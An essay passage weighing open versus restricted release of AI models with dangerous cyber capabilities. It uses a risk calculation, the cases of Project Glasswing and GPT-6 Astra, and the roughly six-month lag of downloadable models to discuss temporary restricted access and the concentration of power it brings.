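Giving everyone capable AI also gives it to people who want to do harm. Suppose 100 million people can use a system that could help with a catastrophic attack, one in a million of them tries, and each attempt has a 3% chance of success. There would be about 100 attempts and a 95% chance that at least one succeeded. If only 50 organisations with 1,000 employees each had access, the chance would be about 0.15%, even if their staff were no more trustworthy than anyone else. But those 50 organisations would have a capability nobody else could match.

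AI companies faced this choice in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected organisations. Under Project Glasswing, these organisations were to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, though OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

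A commenter on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* cites Glasswing as evidence against the essay, since Anthropic tried to get the flaws fixed instead of keeping them secret and planning a takeover. This is some evidence about how one company behaves, but Anthropic chose who would get the model, so the example also fits the essay's claim that everyone else would depend on the goodwill of whoever was ahead.

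Restricted release makes most sense as a temporary measure. A reader of *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* suggests adding a stage to the gradual plan, before everyone gets the next system, for people to identify its most destructive uses and develop defences. Glasswing resembles this, because attackers can't use a flaw that somebody has already repaired. But the balance of power is weakest during that stage. Giving early access to legislatures, courts and independent evaluators as well as companies would help, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favour sharing capabilities among several parties for this reason.

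The delay may be short whatever the companies decide, because models that anyone can download have trailed the frontier in cyber capabilities by only about half a year. If that gap persists, a company that withholds a model gives defenders about six months to prepare and keeps its exclusive power for no longer than that. Six months may be enough to repair a widely used program, but it would be far too short to protect a population against a new pathogen, because that requires vaccines, factories and people willing to be vaccinated.
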